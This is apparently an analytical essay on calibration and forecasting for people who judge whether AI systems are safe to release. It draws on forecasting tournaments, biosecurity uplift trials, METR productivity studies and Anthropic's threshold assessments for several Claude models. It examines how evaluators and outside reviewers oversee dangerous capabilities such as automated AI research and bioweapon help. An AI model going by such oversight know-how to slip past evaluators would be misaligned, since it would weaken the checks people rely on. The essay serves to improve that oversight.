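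Choosing good forecasters and putting them together helped more than training did. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues placed the top 2% of the first year's forecasters in separate teams and called them superforecasters. Halfway through the time a question was open, the superforecasters scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams and 0.32 for untrained ones (lower is better). Some of this advantage may have come from effort, since the superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and ordinary teams made 1.6.

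Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, offer some evidence that general training transfers to forecasts. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training in an app modestly reduced the students' overconfidence and improved their calibration and Brier scores, but only when the training was more challenging. This result is more encouraging than the petroleum one, but it comes from a statistical comparison of similar students, which is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

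### Practising on real cases

A company could avoid the problem of transfer by training evaluators on cases from their own field. Doussau and colleagues tried this with the 148 cancer specialists who predicted the results of clinical trials. A randomly chosen group first predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. This training made no significant difference to the accuracy or calibration of their later predictions.

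The specialists were well calibrated without training, so there was little to correct. Five cases are also too few for useful performance feedback. Even if someone's 80% predictions are perfectly calibrated, three or fewer out of five will come true about a quarter of the time, and that person may wrongly conclude that they are overconfident. An AI company that showed its evaluators how their last five verdicts had turned out would have the same problem.

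Feedback did help the medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. The researchers randomly divided the interns into three groups, who diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then 10 new ones. On the first 20, one group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it.

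On the new X-rays, the interns who had received no feedback got 49% right, with an average confidence of 5.7 out of 10. The two groups that had received feedback got 65% and 68% right, with an average confidence of 6.4. Unlike the intelligence analysts, they became more confident, but their accuracy rose even more. They were also better calibrated, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because they judged their own confidence better or just read X-rays better.

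If the interns became better calibrated because they got better at reading X-rays, the most useful calibration training for some evaluators might be a course in AI testing. But the interns had little experience, and practice might do less for specialists. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy only on easy X-rays, though the test included very few hard ones.

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) made the more basic objection that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They argued that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they consider the events independent.

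Suppose ten AI systems all rely on the same safeguard, so that all ten will be safe if it holds and all ten will fail if attackers break it. An evaluator who correctly believes the safeguard has an 80% chance of holding should give each system an 80% chance of being safe. But the evaluator will look badly calibrated whatever happens, because the share of systems that turn out to be safe will be either 100% or zero. Feedback on these ten verdicts would wrongly teach the evaluator to be more confident if the safeguard held and far less confident if it broke.

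### A trial with AI evaluators

None of these experiments trained people who judge AI systems, or tested anyone on readiness judgments. A trial that did would need questions whose answers arrive within weeks. The organisers could use seed questions, whose answers they already know or soon will. For example, they could ask evaluators how likely a hired team is to get past a model's bioweapon safeguards within 40 hours, or ask for a 90% range for the model's score on a test that nobody has run yet. The questions should cover many unrelated systems, so that one broken safeguard doesn't determine half of the answers.

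The organisers would assign evaluators at random to one of three courses of equal length. The first would use trivia, the second would use questions about past AI systems, and the third would teach AI testing without practice in stating confidence. If the second group did better than the first, that would suggest that practice should come from the evaluators' own field. The third group would show how much evaluators improve just by learning more about the subject. To test Babadimas and colleagues' explanation, the organisers could remind half of the trivia group, just before the final test, to use their training. The organisers should count all evaluators in their assigned groups, including those who skipped the material.

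The test should include both ranges and probabilities, and both easy and hard questions. "Safe" should be the right answer about half the time. If most of the systems in the test were dangerous, a course that only made evaluators more suspicious could look like an improvement.

The organisers would also need to find out whether a course had done more than lower people's confidence. They could compare the trained evaluators with untrained ones whose confidence had been lowered by a formula. The formula that Mandel and Barnes used to correct underconfident forecasts also works in reverse. With a = 0.7, it turns 90% into 82% and 60% into 57%. The organisers would choose the value of a that worked best on practice questions, apply it to the untrained group's answers on the final test, and compare Brier scores. If the trained evaluators did no better than these adjusted answers, the company could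 use the formula instead of the course.

The trial would have to be much larger than the one in Adelaide. Suppose the share of ranges that contain the truth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across evaluators. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point improvement, which is what the petroleum students may have achieved, the organisers would need about 100 people in each group. Few companies are likely to have 300 evaluators, so several would probably have to take part, along with outside testers and government institutes.

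Even a trial of this size could not check estimates of very small risks. If evaluators gave each of 200 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the events were really ten times as likely, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of them happened. The organisers would do better to focus on probabilities between about 5% and 95%, where mistakes show up within a few dozen questions.

They should then test everyone again six months later, with no feedback in between. Tournament forecasters kept the benefit of an hour's training for most of a year, but they could check their scores the whole time. Most AI evaluators would have to remember what they had learned without that help.

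## Forecasts about AI checked against results

Nobody has yet tested calibration training on people who judge AI systems, but experts have been forecasting AI's progress for years, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check their accuracy. Evaluators make similar estimates when they judge whether a system is ready to deploy. To judge whether a model makes a bioweapon attack more likely, for example, they have to estimate how well it answers questions about viruses and whether a novice could use those answers in a laboratory. Experts have mostly underestimated how well models answer questions and overestimated how much people can do with the answers.

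### Test scores that rose faster than experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from a tournament the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, including AI. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to four AI results that happened.

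| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are correlated, because fast progress in AI would raise them all. Even so, the chance that all four happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance of the whole set, and the experts' imply at most 8.6%. Bad luck can't easily explain the superforecasters' figures. The experts' figures were also too low, but bad luck could plausibly explain theirs.

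The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For its *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by several groups, including LEAP, with 18 months of results. The table shows some of his comparisons. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard math problems, comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a study by the institute.

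| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, who was above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

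Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and they were off by only a little. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Company leaders see unreleased models and decide what to build next, so they may well know more than outsiders. But they also profit from optimism, and Todd's comparison is limited evidence for relying on their forecasts. It covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. It doesn't test whether the same leaders would notice a slowdown.

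Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive timetable, underestimated AI revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

Todd also explains why his own early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misread small gains. If a score keeps doubling at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. An evaluator may make the same mistake and think the danger is still remote when a model's score on a test of dangerous skills rises from 2% to 4%, although four more doublings would take it to 64%.

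### A famous problem, expected in 2054

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof-checking software Lean checked every step, and the community behind it certified the proof as correct in *Lean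 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The researchers' median was therefore 28 years too late, on a forecast made less than two years before the event. They had all published at leading AI conferences, so ignorance of the field can't explain the error. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems no one had solved before. But by autumn 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), ten of the 49 open research problems in a FrontierMath collection had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

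A 28-year error in a median forecast isn't enough to show gross overconfidence. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and someone can give a late median while thinking an early date quite possible. In the previous survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the researchers in the later survey spread their probabilities in a similar way, they thought an early proof unlikely but possible.

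A smaller group of forecasters did allow for an early date. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030 and a 7.3% chance that it would take until after January 2070. A result before 2030 would make their median years too late, but it would not be very surprising given their probabilities.

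The Metaculus question also requires that the AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge recounts guiding Claude's approach until near the end, so even a computer-checked proof may not qualify. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they predict that a model "can't" do something but don't specify how much human help is allowed.

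Long-range median forecasts can also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before. A company that had planned around the previous survey's date would have lost more than a decade of expected preparation time in a year, before any of the forecast dates arrived.

### Ranges that mostly held

Even when a forecaster's best guess is wrong, the result may fall within the range they considered likely. Researchers can't check this for most published forecasts about AI, because those forecasts give only a single number.

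An exception is a survey of 421 people, taken around the start of 2025, about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written by a research group that tracks AI, gives their medians and also the share of their 80% ranges that contained the result:

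| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
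| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the result, close to the 80% the forecasters had claimed. Before their training, the petroleum students in Adelaide also gave 80% ranges, but theirs contained the right answer 42% of the time. On this evidence, people who follow AI closely can give reasonable ranges for the coming year.

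The benchmark with the more accurate median had less accurate ranges. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the ranges didn't include the result. Only 13% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified left out the result, although the median was 7 points too high.

Luck also contributed to the excellent median forecast for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. The median afterwards was about 10% too high because, according to Epoch AI, forecasters read slightly too much into a single release.

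The 77% has several limitations. Ranges were optional, and only about a third of those who answered each question gave a valid one, perhaps the more careful third. Everyone also predicted the same seven results, so this is closer to seven tests of a crowd than to 906 separate tests of judgment. If every result had been as surprising as the revenue figure, the same people could have looked badly overconfident. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the 86% may refer to the earlier figure.

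Todd's ranges are less reassuring, but there are only five. He counts three of his formal forecasts as inside their ranges, and the other two were far too low. Even if all five had been well-calibrated 80% ranges, he would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing at least two. Some of the forecasts he counts as inside, such as the one for revenue at the end of 2026, had not come due when he wrote.

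### What AI knows about viruses

Forecasts about biology bear most directly on release decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

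Within months of answering, the participants turned out to be wrong by at least five years. The institute thinks the experts were underestimating models that already existed. That error is easier to fix than poor forecasting, because someone can show the experts the latest test results. Evaluators at an AI company see those results first, so they are less likely to make this mistake than a professor who last used a chatbot a year ago.

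The error mattered because the experts' estimates of danger depended on whether AI could match top virologists on the test. Their median estimate of the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3% a year. If AI matched the virologists, the estimate rose to 1.5%. An expert who gave both estimates but assumed that AI was years away from passing would have put the risk at a fifth of what their own estimates implied. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the underlying study, also found that the estimate fell to 0.4% if companies adopted safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

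Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate. It rests on the assumption that a model that answers virologists' questions well will also help people do harmful things, and experts have erred in the other direction on that point.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone, without instructions, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless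 virus.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

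The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Chance can't explain the error in the forecasts for the group with AI. If each novice had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be less than 1%. The median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group may have been roughly right, because at that rate five or fewer of 76 would succeed about 9% of the time.

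Dropouts don't explain the gap either. Hong and colleagues counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. But among the 64 people in the AI group who attended regularly, four successes would still be a rate of only about 6%.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is less certain that they were wrong about how much AI helps. Their medians imply that AI would make success a little more than twice as likely. The trial had only nine successes, so its 95% interval for that ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes the forecast. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task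 about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The virologists did worst on the success rates, but their medians of 30% and 40% imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, their main mistake seems to have been about novices rather than about AI. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it was at first.

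The ranking of the three groups is also uncertain. Neither the difference between the virologists and everyone else nor the difference between the superforecasters and the experts was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the superforecasters came first and the virologists last in more than 75% of the samples. That order is therefore likely, but a company shouldn't choose its reviewers based on one trial.

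Between the second week and the eighth, novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while novices with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Earlier panels badly underestimated the pace of progress, so these forecasters may have overcorrected.

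In the 2025 survey scored by Epoch AI, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" that year. Many doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI did raise the rating, so these forecasters had expected too little of AI by the company's measure, whereas forecasters in Active Site's trial had expected too much. The two results are compatible because the trial used models from mid-2025 and counted how many novices succeeded, while OpenAI judged what its models could do. The same expert could therefore look too cautious or too relaxed, depending on who decides the outcome.

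### Developers who felt faster than they were

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested how well 16 experienced software developers could judge AI's help in their own work. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The table shows how much AI changed the time per task, so a minus sign means faster work.

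| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. The 95% interval for the measured change in time runs from +2% to +39%, so even its low end is far from the 20% reduction they believed in. Weeks of direct experience had changed their estimate by only 4 percentage points. The developers gave single estimates without ranges, which show a large error but not how sure they were.

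They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Doctors who X-ray only some of their patients similarly don't learn what X-rays of the others would have shown. An evaluator who uses a new model every day may also be confident but wrong about how much it speeds up research, and have no way of noticing.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. METR reports the returning developers' result as a "speedup of -18%" because the figure is again the change in time. The intervals run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

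METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks and people that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

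The returning developers' 18% is close to the 20% that the group wrongly believed in 2025. If the 18% is about right, a belief that was badly wrong one year became roughly accurate the next because the tools changed, not because anyone's judgment improved. An evaluator's record with one generation of models may therefore not carry over to the next.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expects answers about speed to be higher because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. By comparison, someone who finishes tasks in 18% less time works about 1.2 times as fast.

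The survey didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show how wrong these workers were. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic. METR leans slightly towards this explanation, but says they may instead be giving too much weight to that result or doing work in which AI helps less. The follow-up trial is a reason to doubt that they were more realistic, since lower estimates are better only if the higher ones were wrong, as the experiments on calibration training showed. METR recommends that AI companies,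 some of which already survey their staff, ask managers or productivity researchers about gains instead of relying on individual employees.

### No single direction to correct

Raising every forecast of what AI can do and lowering every forecast of how useful it will be would have improved the forecasts for the virology test, the novice trial and the 2025 developer trial, but worsened those for revenue and SWE-Bench Verified. Revenue reflects how much people use AI, and forecasters put it at about half the true figure. The SWE-Bench Verified forecast was already too high.

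These opposite errors may have more to do with timing than with subject. The forecasters who overestimated AI's help were judging models that already existed, while most of those who underestimated its abilities were predicting future ones. Someone who thinks current models are very useful and will improve gradually would make both mistakes. But the pattern includes only two trials of practical help, both from 2025.

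The people who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors about AI do not come from a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

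Which group forecasts best also depends on the question. Superforecasters were furthest off on AI's test scores in 2022 and closest in the novice trial. They gave low figures both times, so they may simply expect less of AI than other people do, which would make them more accurate only when AI does worse than most people expect. Across all 38 questions from 2022, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group did better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

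Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy in the tournament by about one standard deviation. But it did not correct errors that most forecasters shared, such as underestimating AI's progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term dangers. Those who had best forecast test scores and hydrogen prices were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who had done worst. The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust.

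## Release judgments on real AI systems and what happened afterwards

Unlike forecasts of AI's test scores and revenue, the judgments behind a release seldom come with numbers and dates that would let people check them later. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is a partial exception, because the company asked its staff a question with a three-month deadline, and METR later described the questionnaire in detail.

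### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company treats this ability as a threshold because a model that can do AI research might speed up AI progress dangerously. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's rules would have required a detailed argument about the resulting risks.

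Anthropic had set cutoff scores on research tasks. If a model scored below them, Anthropic could conclude without much further argument that the model had not reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoffs, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Specialist teams summarized the evidence, another internal team criticized the summary, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

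Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate entry-level research or engineering jobs with the methods available then or in the near future. But some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Both can be true only if such scaffolding was not going to arrive soon, which was hard to know. An experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the model's performance on one test.

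The survey mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made that promise partly to avoid depending on such subjective judgments. But Anthropic used the survey in its February Risk Report as the main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### What "under 50%" can hide

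The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below a 50% chance. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% had to choose the same answer. So even if everyone chose "unlikely", they could all have put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

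The deadline should have made these answers easy to score. Suppose the model could not do the job by May, as METR's evidence suggests. An employee who had put the chance that it could at 1% would get a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who had put it at 49% would get 0.24, about the same as for always saying 50%. The form doesn't provide enough information to work out the score for any of the 16 employees.

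Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. If all five had meant a chance of at least 50%, the group's average would have been at least about 16%, even if the other eleven had thought it impossible. Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

One of the five never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say. METR removed this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

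It was reasonable to ask again, since people misread survey questions, but Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the one in the question, nobody corrected them. Checking answers on only one side will lower the final estimate even if people misread the question equally often in both directions. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

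The form may have encouraged low answers. Employees could see the safety level at stake in the title and read in the opening that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem, but employees could work out from the form which answer the company expected.

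METR also doubted that the employees were calibrated. In its 2025 trial, developers had believed that AI made them faster when it made them slower. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better scaffolding. It considered the small sample a minor issue too, which seems right, because the range would still have been 0 to 50% if 160 employees had chosen the same answer.

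### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic's argument also had a gap, because it addressed only full automation. METR argued that AI could accelerate progress dramatically without it. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but wanted an argument for it.

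METR rated both the reasoning behind each main claim and its own agreement with the claim. Four of the claims were:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
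| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but was unsure about the step between them. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field.

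Those months of use are fairly good evidence of what the model could do, because many users were trying to get as much work out of it as possible, and anyone who managed to replace a researcher with it would have had reasons to announce it. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. The judgment seems to have been right, yet the survey gives little reason to think that the same method would work for a more capable model.

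METR and Anthropic exchanged material and drafts for more than seven weeks before METR sent its finished reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let METR publish its criticism without redactions. Because of the exchange, Anthropic also planned to correct its summary of the survey. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's account of its evidence even when the review comes too late to affect the release.

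### A threshold that moved

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The threshold was now whether AI had compressed two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic surveyed its staff again, compared the model's mistakes with the work of its own researchers, examined the trend in its models' abilities and brought in outside testers.

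Mythos Preview's abilities were above the previous trend, which could have been a sign that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic attributed the jump to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Readers could at least tell from this that the evidence had become less clear, though not by how much.

By August, Anthropic had again updated its thresholds, both for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports the new wording for AI research:

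| Assessment | What would count as crossing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Not crossed |
| April 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| August 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI sped it up | Not crossed, with less confidence |

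If an evaluator had said in February that there was a 30% chance of a model crossing the threshold by August, the August verdict could not have shown whether 30% was a good estimate, because it used a different criterion. A model might double the pace of research without being able to replace even an entry-level employee, and the reverse is also possible.

The threshold based on the pace of progress may well be a better definition, and the change was not necessarily a way to avoid an unwelcome result. Unlike NASA's relaxed standard for turbine blades, the new threshold covers a danger that METR thought the February argument had missed. But the three verdicts of "not crossed" each used a different definition, so they don't form a continuous record and can't be counted as three successes.

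### Was it a factor of two?

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

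On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data this time.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

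The interval from 1.3 to 3 can be turned into a probability that the true factor is above 2. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the interval is the square root of 1.3 × 3, or about 1.97, and the probability is slightly under half. With a central estimate of 1.9, which Mowshowitz also gives, and a similar spread, it is roughly 40%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% could say either "not yet by a factor of 2" or "plausibly crossed", even though the two statements sound opposed.

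The answer also depends on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 70% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. Anthropic treated the cause as important in April, when it set aside Mythos Preview's above-trend gains. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that, under her reading of the policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

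Some experts had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the top of his range only just reaches the bottom of METR's. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Both underestimated the speedup, as most forecasters underestimated AI test scores.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers work faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers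 at both organisations were very uncertain. Another reviewer with the same access might therefore have reached a different estimate.

A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold for automated research had not been triggered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision but agreed with the one on biological weapons. He thinks that most such decisions are good, but that Anthropic makes them by gathering a lot of data and then going with "vibes".

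Expert teams had used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biology research, and graders gave none of the plans more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. If a company has not said in advance whether a 5 or an 8 would change its mind, nobody can later show that it misread the result.

### From "very low" to "low"

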